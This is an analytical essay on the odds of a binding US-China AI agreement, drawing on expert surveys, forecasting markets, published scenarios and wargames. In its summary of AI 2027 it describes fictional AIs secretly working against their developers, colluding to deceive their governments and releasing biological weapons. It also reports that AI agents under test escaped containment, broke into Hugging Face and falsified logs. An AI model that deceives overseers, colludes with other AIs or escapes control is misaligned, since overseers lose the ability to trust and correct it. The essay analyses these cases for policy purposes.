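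Critics pointed out that the share of votes an outcome is expected to get can differ from its probability. One panelist might be certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of colleagues will call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. If asked for the average share they expect, both would answer 23%, although they expect very different futures. If the second panelist reported the most likely share instead, the answer would be zero.

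One of the report's authors first defended presenting the numbers as probabilities, as long as the text added that each scenario was only the "best matching" one. But in early December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose rapid progress. It made the same change to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

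The odd question was meant to make the predictions possible to score. Nobody can objectively score a vague description of the future, but the panel's vote in 2030 will provide a number to compare the predictions with. CFR's sliders have no equivalent, so in 2035 there will be no way to settle whether governance turned out to be a 29 or a 45, or to show that any respondent was wrong.

CFR's headline figure, "More than 80% of experts expect fragmented governance," is a share of respondents, though it is easy to misread as an 80% chance of fragmentation. If all 362 respondents had given coherent governance a 40% chance, every one of them could have chosen the fragmented half, and the figure would have been 100%.

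The options a survey offers also affect its results. Critics complained that LEAP's slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress, including AI that could do about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. That assumption looks much less ambitious now than in 2025, but the general worry remains that people tend to treat the lowest option as the cautious one.

The wording of a question can distort estimates of small probabilities even more. In an earlier survey by the institute, the public's median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, but one in 15 million when it asked for odds of one in some number and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Wording might affect experts less than the public, but a treaty by 2030 is also an unlikely event with no obvious probability, so it could shift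 their answers too.

### Experts' preferences

Some surveys that seem to be about the prospects for an agreement instead measure what experts want. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security*. Most put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they personally find acceptable, and they leaned toward caution over speed. Their backing would help a president win support for a treaty. But according to the report's foreword, this judgement has not been enough to move the institutions that need to act on it, which is a good reason not to treat the judgement as a forecast.

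Experts at an October 2025 conference at the University of Pennsylvania recommended starting cooperation where interests overlap most, such as avoiding catastrophes and making systems reliable, according to Henry and Shattuck in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced 11 months later fits that advice well. The experts didn't give probabilities or try to answer whether anything more demanding would follow.

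The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, a survey of 447 experts from 72 countries in late 2025, did ask for predictions. One in five respondents named technology governance as the area where international cooperation will grow most over the next decade. Because this only ranks areas against each other, technology governance could place high even if cooperation barely grows. The other answers were bleak, with 71% expecting the United Nations to lose influence and 70% expecting China to try to take Taiwan by force. If China did so, the route to a treaty that CFR's respondents consider most promising would probably close.

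### Missing Chinese experts

Only 3% of the CFR respondents who gave a location, about seven people, were based in East Asia and the Pacific, a region that includes Japan, South Korea and Australia as well as China. The view that a US-Chinese deal is the most likely route to binding rules therefore comes almost entirely from the American side.

Some Chinese specialists said publicly that they were cautiously optimistic after the Beijing summit, but too few were quoted to represent Chinese experts as a whole. A survey of Chinese officials and researchers would be especially useful on points where Americans can only guess, such as whether Beijing would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres. However, respondents might hesitate to contradict official policy, even anonymously.

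Selection also affects survey results in less obvious ways. In the CFR survey, 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected only a few actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, against 32% of those aged 65 and over, so a younger sample would have given a different picture of how many countries a treaty needs to cover. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to take part in a survey or workshop about its risks, particularly one supported by the Future of Life Institute, which supported both the AI Pathways workshop and the national security survey.

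### Whether policy experts and forecasters disagree

The CFR responses are consistent with the Metaculus forecast, which gave a 25% chance that the United States and China would both be parties to an AI treaty before 2035. CFR's respondents seem more pessimistic, but forecasters who give a treaty a 25% chance also expect not to see one.

LEAP allows a fairer comparison, because its groups answer the same questions. The institute found no systematic differences between policy professionals, economists, computer scientists and people in industry, and few between experts and superforecasters. However, most of those questions were about the technology and its effects, and policy professionals' knowledge should help most in forecasting what governments will do. Even there, it may not always help. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) found in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of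 Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders.

When LEAP's experts and superforecasters disagree, the experts usually expect faster AI progress, and even they have underestimated it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best AI system would score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. If experts also expect the most alarming capabilities years too late, they may expect the political response too late as well. But faster progress could just as easily convince both governments that slowing down is too risky.

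## How published scenarios and wargames portray an agreement

In the most widely read scenarios about advanced AI, the United States and China make a deal in 2028 or 2029. As forecasts, those dates would be much earlier than the history of treaties suggests. However, two of the three deals come only after AI has become far more capable than people, and in the third scenario, the authors decided from the start that the United States would make only good choices.

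*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an imaginary AI race month by month to two different endings, a "slowdown" and a "race". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group behind it, the AI Futures Project. In July 2026 the group published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, which presents a policy proposal called Plan A as a story.

| | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | *AI 2027*, race ending | Plan A |
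|---|---|---|---|
| When | July 2028, after talks fail in December 2027 | 2029, after the US refuses a pause in late 2027 | After a presidential decision in 2028 or 2029 |
| Parties | US and China, with their AIs negotiating | US and China, with their AIs negotiating | US and China, later joined by others |
| What brings it about | Danger of war, very fast progress, public support | An arms race in AI-designed weapons | Repeated shocks from new AI models |
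| What it limits | Which AIs the new chips can run | Weapons, and which AIs the new chips can run | Training, then the capability of new models |
| Verification | Monitored replacement of chips | Monitored replacement of chips | Chip tracking, audited data centres, open research |
| Does it hold? | Yes, but China's government falls in 2030 | Yes, but the AI that enforces it kills almost everyone | Yes, at least until 2040 |

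### The two endings of AI 2027

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AIs take over most of its research during 2027. That autumn its researchers find signs that their best model is secretly working against them, and someone leaks their memo about it to the press. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop and investigate while a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

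In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The US government then gives OpenBrain most of the computing power of its American competitors, and China, afraid of falling behind for good, considers going to war to force a mutual slowdown. In December, diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspection agency, but choose none of them. The engineers think tamper-resistant monitors on chips could work, but neither government trusts the monitors to catch cheating or wants to look as if it is giving in.

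By the following summer, both countries rely on superhuman AIs for advice. The Chinese AI secretly tells the American one that it doesn't care about China and would willingly betray it. The two AIs agree to divide the resources of space between themselves and write a peace treaty as a decoy for the public. Together they design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both agreements, and each country will replace its chips with ones that can run only Consensus-1. The White House learns the real terms, but the Chinese government doesn't. In 2030, China's AI systems help protesters overthrow that government.

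In the race ending, the committee continues development. China's leader offers "unprecedented concessions" for a pause, and most Americans want to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop while they are winning. A 2029 deal ends a huge arms buildup, again by replacing both countries' AIs with Consensus-1. This time both original AIs and Consensus-1 are misaligned, meaning they have goals their makers did not intend. Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in mid-2030.

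Both endings include a treaty, but human negotiators fail in both. The failures are more useful to a forecaster because they have familiar political causes: the leader sees no reason to stop, the follower can't offer enough, and nobody trusts the inspections. The successes depend on AI systems that can design a treaty, persuade both governments to accept it and enforce it afterwards. In the slowdown ending, the two countries start replacing their chips almost as soon as they agree, and no senator obstructs the agreement.

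The authors wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most likely to them, and added the other ending to show a more hopeful outcome. Their best guess in 2025 was therefore that China would offer a pause and the United States would refuse it.

The treaty date in AI 2027 depends on how quickly AI advances. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to reach human level, though their median estimates were somewhat later. By July 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to a podcast interview with him (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). In the scenario, this happens around August 2027, and the slowdown treaty follows 11 months later. The same gap after the newer estimate would put the treaty in late 2029.

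A treaty like the one in the slowdown ending would probably count for the Metaculus question about a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. It would not count as a moratorium for the Manifold question, because AI progress and economic growth continue very rapidly in that ending.

The AI Futures Project has since changed one of the story's main assumptions. In its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain enters 2027 with two American rivals only a month behind it. That looks more like the real industry, and it would make a slowdown harder to start, because a company that stopped to check its model would lose its lead to an American rival before China had time to catch up.

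### Plan A

In Plan A, people negotiate the agreement before there is superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly everything. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. Co-author Thomas Larsen said they wanted to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a long explanation by a co-author of the earlier scenario, several alarming AI models appear in the late 2020s, and the US government concludes that it has lost control of the situation. Analysts warn that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, so the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI together. China agrees because it has similar fears about the technology and, since it is losing the race, would be better off with an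 enforced tie.

Both countries then declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, training resumes after long negotiations, on the condition that frontier companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. The companies don't have to release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who had them could remove the safeguards. From the early 2030s, the two governments together raise a shared limit on AI capability. They pause again when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

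To check on each other, the countries would first have to find the chips. Most are in data centres as large as small cities, and the countries could use sales records to find many of the others. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. They would move these to sites that the other side's auditors can visit, and put inspectors in the few factories that make new ones. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet and would take one or two years to get ready. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it would cost less than $10 billion at first and later add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

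The authors don't expect the deal to last forever, which is partly why they reject a permanent pause. They note that the START nuclear treaties collapsed after about 30 years. The hidden 1.5% of chips could also be used to train a dangerous AI after a decade or more, and better algorithms would eventually let people train one on ordinary university computers.

As a precaution against the deal breaking down, the plan would have China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips before they arrived. The reverse would happen in Mongolia, so neither country could use the chips it had built up during the deal to race ahead.

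Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. If that means a deal by about 2030, the lower end is close to the staged model's 6% for signature by the end of that year, but the upper end is more than three times as high. The range is optimistic for an agreement that demands much more than a simple cap on training. It makes more sense given the team's view that AI will soon automate its own development, because a shock that large could frighten both governments into moving unusually fast.

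The most serious objection concerns the terms of the deal, which would give China access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, pointed out that these are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept, while a deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Plan A avoids this problem by assuming that the United States behaves wisely. The scenario requires China to behave realistically, so it gives careful reasons why China would agree, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a real president and 67 senators would.

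One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that most politicians see AI and China as separate issues, and that a government this frightened might simply take over the AI companies. Another questioned the authors' claim that China would gain little by cheating because a covert project would have less than a 10% chance of winning. That commenter argued that slowing America down could be a victory in itself. This seems right, but slowing America down is also a reason for China to sign even if it never cheats.

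Kokotajlo also doesn't expect Plan A to much resemble a treaty. He compares it to the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War, when officials from the two countries were in constant contact despite their mutual suspicion. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. If that happened, AI development could slow dramatically while every forecasting question about a signed treaty resolved no. Manifold's moratorium question could still resolve yes, since it accepts coordinated national policies.

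### Scenarios from other authors

The three agreements above come from one small group of people, who all expect AI to start improving itself soon. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has five scenarios, one of which assumes the opposite. In this scenario, AI developers run out of high-quality data, extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains, and AI agents struggle with tasks with many steps. By 2029, slower and more decentralised AI either gives many people access to technology they trust or leads to a wave of cyberattacks and a public backlash.

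A US-Chinese cap on training would achieve very little in that world. Governments would have more reason to cooperate on preventing misuse of AI that was already widely available, and many more of them would have to take part. The scenario's assumption about agents now looks wrong, because by late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But the scenario still shows how a treaty might never arrive because governments stop seeing the need for one.

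Middle powers have little influence in either of the AI Futures Project's long scenarios. In *AI 2027*, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in, but the United States doesn't agree to pause. In Plan A, other countries receive data centres and a share of the new wealth in return for following the rules, but they have little say in what the rules are.

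Canada has run an exercise from a middle power's point of view. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, brought together people from government, universities and business for a day in spring 2025. CIGI's resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urged governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately. The advice is about preparing for other countries' AI, which may be the most realistic role for a country that can't build the leading models.

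### What happens in the wargames

Players in wargames sometimes reach agreements. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race between the United States and China and between developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years described international agreements, and the difficulty of making them robust, as a recurring theme. They also found that cybersecurity and unexpected crises strongly affected how games turned out. Cybersecurity may be connected to the difficulty of making agreements robust, because a country's promise to stop training means less if it can steal its rival's model.

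Kokotajlo and his co-authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises while writing *AI 2027*. They say the games forced them to be much more concrete than discussions of AI strategy usually are. But the games helped shape the scenario, so the two are not independent evidence. If players often refused a pause and the authors then wrote a scenario in which the president refuses one, a forecaster should count the two refusals as one piece of evidence.

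RAND, the American research institute, runs the largest series of these wargames. Girven, who works on the series, reported 52 sessions in a year, using nine crises. Sessions last two hours, and the players usually act as the president's most senior national security advisers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants about the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to create.

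Another RAND crisis scenario is more relevant to an agreement with China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four sessions with 50 players in total. Only 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of them in the same session, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

The game opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

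The players' approach to China depended almost entirely on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the two countries would have to cooperate quickly to lock down their networks. They couldn't prepare for a fight over Taiwan and ask Beijing for close cooperation at the same time, so they made it a high priority to find out who was behind the attack.

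The same AI disaster could therefore lead the two countries to cooperate or turn against each other, depending on what they believe in the first few days. A forecast that a serious accident will produce a treaty also depends on whether Washington and Beijing would agree that it was an accident.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often players in any of these series reached an agreement. A count would be meaningless for the RAND games because everyone is on the American side. The players can recommend talks with China, but nobody plays China to accept or refuse. The Two Moonshots exercise, which Predd, Chessen and Smith described in 2025, has the same basic format, with a facilitator playing the American national security adviser.

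### Why detailed stories feel too likely

Added detail can mislead even professional forecasters. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that US-Soviet relations would be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability, even though a suspension with an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. The invasion explained why relations might break down, which made a suspension easier to imagine.

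A deal like Plan A needs at least four things to happen. The probabilities here are illustrative, and each one assumes that the previous steps have already happened:

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| New AI models alarm the US government enough for it to want a slowdown | 60% | 60% |
| The president offers China a deal | 50% | 30% |
| The two countries agree on terms | 50% | 15% |
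| They install monitoring that both of them trust | 60% | 9% |

None of the steps is unlikely on its own, but the deal has only a 9% chance. Suppose that, if there is a deal, there is a one in 20 chance that China builds its data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. Adding that detail makes the story more memorable but lowers its probability to 0.45%, or about one in 220.

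Forecasters who split an event into steps can also make the reverse mistake of setting the later probabilities too low, because they often forget how much the world would have changed by then. A government frightened enough to want a slowdown would probably try hard to get one, and its fear might reassure Beijing that the offer was serious. Raising the second step to 80% and the third to 70% gives a 20% chance of a deal. Both 20% and the earlier 9% fall within the range that Kokotajlo's team gave, so multiplying steps doesn't narrow the forecast much unless there is good evidence for the individual probabilities.

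An agreement by any route is also more likely than an agreement by one particular route, so there could still be a treaty in 2028 even if *AI 2027* is wrong about nearly everything that happens in it. For example, if a quiet deal without a public scare had a 4% chance and a deal after a military crisis had a 3% chance, the total would rise from 9% to 16%, as long as the three routes didn't overlap.

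### What scenarios and games are good for

Wargames can make an agreement look easier to reach than it is, because players don't answer to voters or the Senate. Someone acting as president can share American algorithms with China without facing political consequences. But players also have to build trust and find a compromise before the session ends, while real diplomats have months, and this can make an agreement look harder to reach.

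Designers also decide which moves are possible. RAND's researchers start their games with a crisis because they expect US policy on advanced AI to develop mostly in response to specific incidents. They may well be right, but the games can't confirm it because no group plays through a quiet year in which officials slowly negotiate a treaty.

The usual defence of these exercises is that they were never meant to estimate probabilities. RAND's stated goal is preparedness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares AI scenarios to military planning for a war over Taiwan, which the Pentagon has to do even if nobody agrees on how likely a war is. This defence works well for RAND's games and Plan A, but less well for *AI 2027*, whose stated goal was "predictive accuracy". Someone who needs a probability of a treaty can use the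 exercises only to decide which conditions to ask about.

Scenarios can change the events they describe. Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people, including Vice President JD Vance, have read *AI 2027*. A story in which a president refuses a pause could make a real president more willing to accept one, and so help make its own prediction wrong.

The most valuable results for a forecaster are the gaps that players and authors repeatedly encounter. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, players had no agreed threshold for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, so they spent their time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to consider whether to share intelligence about the threat only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. The incident channel between Washington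 and Beijing also lacks an agreed threshold for a crisis.

Plan A's monitoring devices would take a year or two to develop, so a president who wanted a verified deal in 2029 would need that work to begin by 2027 or 2028, probably before most voters or senators were interested in a treaty. Otherwise the two governments would have to either sign an agreement they couldn't check or wait for the equipment.

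## Forecasts that depend on a catastrophe, a thaw or fast AI progress

Most scenarios and wargames begin with a trigger, an event expected to move states to agree. Plan A depends on a run of alarming AI models, and RAND's games open with a crisis. People who expect a real agreement usually think it will follow a trigger too, whether an AI catastrophe, a thaw between the United States and China, or AI progress too fast for governments to ignore. These are all conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming that another occurs.

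### From conditional forecasts to an overall one

Let A be an agreement by a certain date and C a catastrophe by the same date. P(A|C) is the probability of an agreement if there is a catastrophe, and P(A|not C) is the probability if there isn't. The overall probability is the average of the two, weighted by how likely a catastrophe is:

P(A) = P(A|C)P(C) + P(A|not C)P(not C)

As a made-up example, suppose a forecaster gives a binding US-Chinese limit on frontier AI a 50% chance by the end of 2030 if there is an AI catastrophe by then, and a 3% chance otherwise. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, the overall chance of an agreement is only 7.7% (0.5 × 10% + 0.03 × 90%).

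A second forecaster who accepts both conditional figures but gives a catastrophe a 40% chance arrives at about 22%. Both forecasters expect the same reactions from governments, so their forecasts differ only because they disagree about how dangerous AI will be in the next four years.

The formula can also be used to work out the chance of a catastrophe implied by a treaty forecast. Metaculus users' forecast that both countries will sign a treaty before 2030 comes to about 19% after adjusting for the date. Combined with the two conditional probabilities in the example, that forecast implies a 34% chance of a catastrophe.

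The 50% in the example is also a stronger assumption than it seems. If the catastrophe is equally likely to happen in any of the four years and an agreement takes two years to negotiate, only a catastrophe in the first two years leaves enough time. Even if every such catastrophe led to an agreement, P(A|C) would be only 50%.

### The argument from catastrophe

The argument that a catastrophe would produce an agreement has four premises:

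1. A serious AI accident or attack happens early enough for governments to respond.
2. Leaders in Washington and Beijing both see the technology as the cause, and don't simply blame each other.
3. They decide that limits shared with their rival would protect them better than anything they could do alone.
4. They settle the terms before the fear wears off.

Some past crises have quickly led to international agreements. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made the United States and the Soviet Union realise that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow for a nuclear crisis, according to Lawfare. The Soviet ambassador recalled that his embassy gave its telegrams to a messenger and could only hope he would not stop on the way. The two countries set up a hotline in 1963. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took five months to adopt a convention on early notification of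 nuclear accidents, and it entered into force a month later.

However, both of these agreements were about communication and didn't restrict missiles or reactors. The 1963 ban on most nuclear tests did restrict the superpowers, but they had been negotiating over tests since 1958. Catastrophes seem to help countries set up warning systems quickly and finish deals they have already partly negotiated, but the United States and China have no partly negotiated limit on frontier AI.

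The second premise could fail if one country blames another for the catastrophe. Before the September summit, The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) listed how to stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack as an open question. In RAND's wargame about a cyberattack on Los Angeles, players wanted either to form a coalition with China or to defend against it, depending on who they thought was responsible.

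Secrecy could cause the same premise to fail. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about Chernobyl until workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. An AI accident inside a closed data centre produces no fallout that other countries could measure, so a government could hide it for much longer. A rival that learns about it later may suspect that it was a weapons test.

A disaster can also start a race, because it shows how powerful the technology is. The bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 frightened many people into supporting international control of atomic energy, and the United States proposed a plan for it in 1946. The plan failed. The Soviet Union had sped up its own programme after Hiroshima, and it tested a bomb in 1949.

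Nuclear arms control talks may have failed in 1946 and succeeded in 1963 mainly because only the United States had the bomb in 1946, while both sides felt exposed after the Cuban missile crisis. If so, the type of AI catastrophe matters more than its size. A rogue system that spread through both American and Chinese networks would give both governments a reason to cooperate, whereas an equally destructive attack ordered by one of them would mostly persuade the other to catch up.

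### What the 2026 break-ins suggest

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More break-ins by AI agents had become public by September, and late that month the US and China announced their incident channel. This sequence fits the argument that a catastrophe would lead to an agreement, but the details support it much less.

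The governments had already agreed to talk before the break-ins. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, says they decided to start an official AI dialogue during Trump's visit to Beijing in May. On July 22, AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026) described the planned talks as an outcome of that summit. The break-ins therefore can't have caused the dialogue, though they could still have influenced what it produced.

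Washington's first reaction was restrained, with the White House monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). By early September, the United States wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested asking laboratories in the US and China to "police themselves" and share information (The Jerusalem Post, *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*).

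Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the notification system to Chinese officials on September 20. He said it was important to move toward more transparency between the two leading AI powers, "just like any cross-border activity", according to Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*. The next day he treated the Hugging Face break-in as a question of corporate liability at home. He told CNBC that it was the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" and that AI laboratories "can slow down any time they want to", according to Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*.

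The final texts don't link the channel to a break-in either. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and China's State Council on the channel, and neither passage mentions a break-in. Journalists made that link. The Thai news site RYT9 wrote on September 5, in *สหรัฐฯ-จีนเตรียมหารือด้าน AI หวังรับมือความเสี่ยงจากการโจมตีทางไซเบอร์*, that concern had grown after several cyberattacks, and described how nearly 700 agents had broken into Hugging Face and falsified logs to cover their tracks.

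Officials don't always give their real reasons, and a government that wants to seem in control has little incentive to say that an accident frightened it into diplomacy. The agenda also matches the break-ins closely enough to suggest a link. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report that the Americans planned to raise the misuse of agentic systems, which act on their own over many steps.

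But better AI could also explain both the break-ins and the talks. On May 8, well before the break-ins, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) called for a dialogue between the governments because of security concerns about Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model with a limited release. The break-ins probably made the incident channel more urgent, but some kind of agreement would probably have been reached without them.

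Four months after AI agents escaped their developer's control in public view, the two governments had not opened talks on any restrictions. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026). This response should lower the estimated probability that a modest incident will be enough to bring about limits on AI. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a catastrophe, which would be far more serious than a break-in at a software company. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) treats the first AI crisis as something that hasn't happened yet.

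### The argument from a thaw

Another view is that distrust is the main obstacle, so an agreement that is impossible now would become possible if relations improved. Each government would worry less that the other would cheat, and a president could make concessions without looking weak.

The September summit seems to support this. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) described Trump as remarkably warm to Xi, a year after he escalated a trade war with China. Besides the AI channel, the summit produced a two-month extension of a trade truce and an agreement to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises.

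But the thaw didn't extend to AI. In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In July, he threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that make AI models (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*). Stanciuc reported that the American negotiators also kept export controls on AI chips out of the September talks, although Beijing has sought to reopen those controls more consistently than any other issue. The incident channel came about despite these disputes.

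Rivals often make limited deals, such as the hotline. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, cite an agreement under which the American and Chinese militaries meet to discuss safety at sea. They find that the two countries can sustain such dialogues if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides benefit. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* similarly recommends starting with threats that officials can discuss in technical terms and on which the two countries' interests generally align.

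Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, argues that diplomacy is essential because competition is so intense (Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*). Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, also thinks practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

Defenders of the thaw argument can reply that rivals can make deals like these because the deals require so little of either side. A cap on training would require letting foreign inspectors into data centres and giving up a possible lead. The history of START fits this reply. Soviet negotiators walked out in 1983, when relations were terrible, and the two countries signed the treaty in 1991, when the Cold War was practically over. The reply seems right about limits on frontier AI, so the incident channel is weak evidence that a cap could also come without a thaw.

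Small deals might still lead to large ones. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* opposes enforceable limits on American AI. It supports talking to Beijing but warns American negotiators that both the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the main powers' battleship fleets, and the Biological Weapons Convention began as talks. A forecaster can use the same two examples as evidence that talks sometimes end in limits.

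Forecasts that depend on a thaw also have to define it separately from any AI treaty, for example as both countries lifting most of their tariffs by a certain date. A treaty would itself be one of the clearest signs that relations had improved, so if it counts toward the thaw, P(A|thaw) will be high because of how the forecaster defined the thaw.

### The TikTok question

Metaculus tested a version of the thaw argument by asking 11 forecasters for the chance of a US-Chinese AI treaty in 2025. They gave 1% if the United States banned TikTok or forced its Chinese owner to sell it, and 5% if it did neither. Metaculus later judged that the ban-or-sale condition had been met and resolved the treaty question as no.

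The 1% forecast therefore did very well, with a Brier score of 0.0001. Metaculus annulled the 5% forecast because its condition, that TikTok was left alone, was never met. Only one forecast in any conditional pair can be scored, so a single pair can't show whether the gap between the two forecasts was right. Testing the gap would take many similar pairs, with the condition coming true in some and not in others.

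The forecasters probably didn't think that a fight over a video app would stop a treaty on AI. It's more likely that they saw a ban as a sign of bad relations, which would make a treaty less likely whatever happened to TikTok. The following invented numbers show that this alone could produce the whole gap:

| Relations between the US and China | Chance of this | Chance of a ban or forced sale | Chance of a treaty |
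|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 10% | 5.5% |
| Bad | 50% | 90% | 0.5% |

In this example, the chance of a treaty is 0.5% if relations are bad and 5.5% if they are good, whether or not there is a ban. If there is a ban, relations are bad nine times out of ten, so the chance of a treaty is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5%, or 1%. If there is no ban, relations are good nine times out of ten, and the same calculation gives 5%. These figures match the forecasts on Metaculus. But cancelling the ban would not have changed relations, so a president who cancelled it in the hope of getting a treaty would not have made one more likely.

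### Conditional probabilities and causes

A conditional probability is how likely one event is once we learn that another has happened. A causal effect is how much making that other event happen would change the likelihood of the first. The two can differ when something else influences both events, as relations do in the TikTok example.

At the AI Pathways workshop, participants thought the United States was three times as likely to limit training computation after a moderate catastrophe as without one. The catastrophe itself may cause some of that gap. Rapid AI progress could explain the rest, since catastrophes are more likely when AI advances quickly, and that speed might lead to limits even without a catastrophe.

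The gap between the two conditional forecasts can also understate how much a catastrophe would change a given government's mind. A catastrophe is more likely under governments that ignore safety, and those governments may be the least willing to sign an agreement.

If treaties tend to follow thaws, a forecaster can treat a thaw as a sign that a treaty is more likely, whether or not thaws cause treaties. Causation matters a great deal to someone trying to bring about an agreement, because they need to know which of the changes they could make would help.

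### The argument from fast AI progress

AI progress could also lead to an agreement without an accident or better relations. The argument is that new models will alarm governments, whose leaders will then consider delay more dangerous than compromise and negotiate fast enough to limit AI before it is too late.

In 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on laboratories to slow AI progress and suggesting that the US government would have to help coordinate binding safety standards around the world, Pringle reported. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss the idea in their September dialogue.

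One objection is that fast progress increases the reward for leading. According to Pringle, Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Sedensky reported that Trump has also resisted calls to slow down, arguing that doing so would help China catch up.

The country in front is harder to persuade because it expects to gain more from racing. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 points to a country, losing is worth −50, and an agreement that ends in a tie is worth zero. A country with a 70% chance of winning expects to gain 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50, or 55 points, from racing. Its rival, with a 30% chance, expects to lose 5, so it should accept a tie even if AI is perfectly safe.

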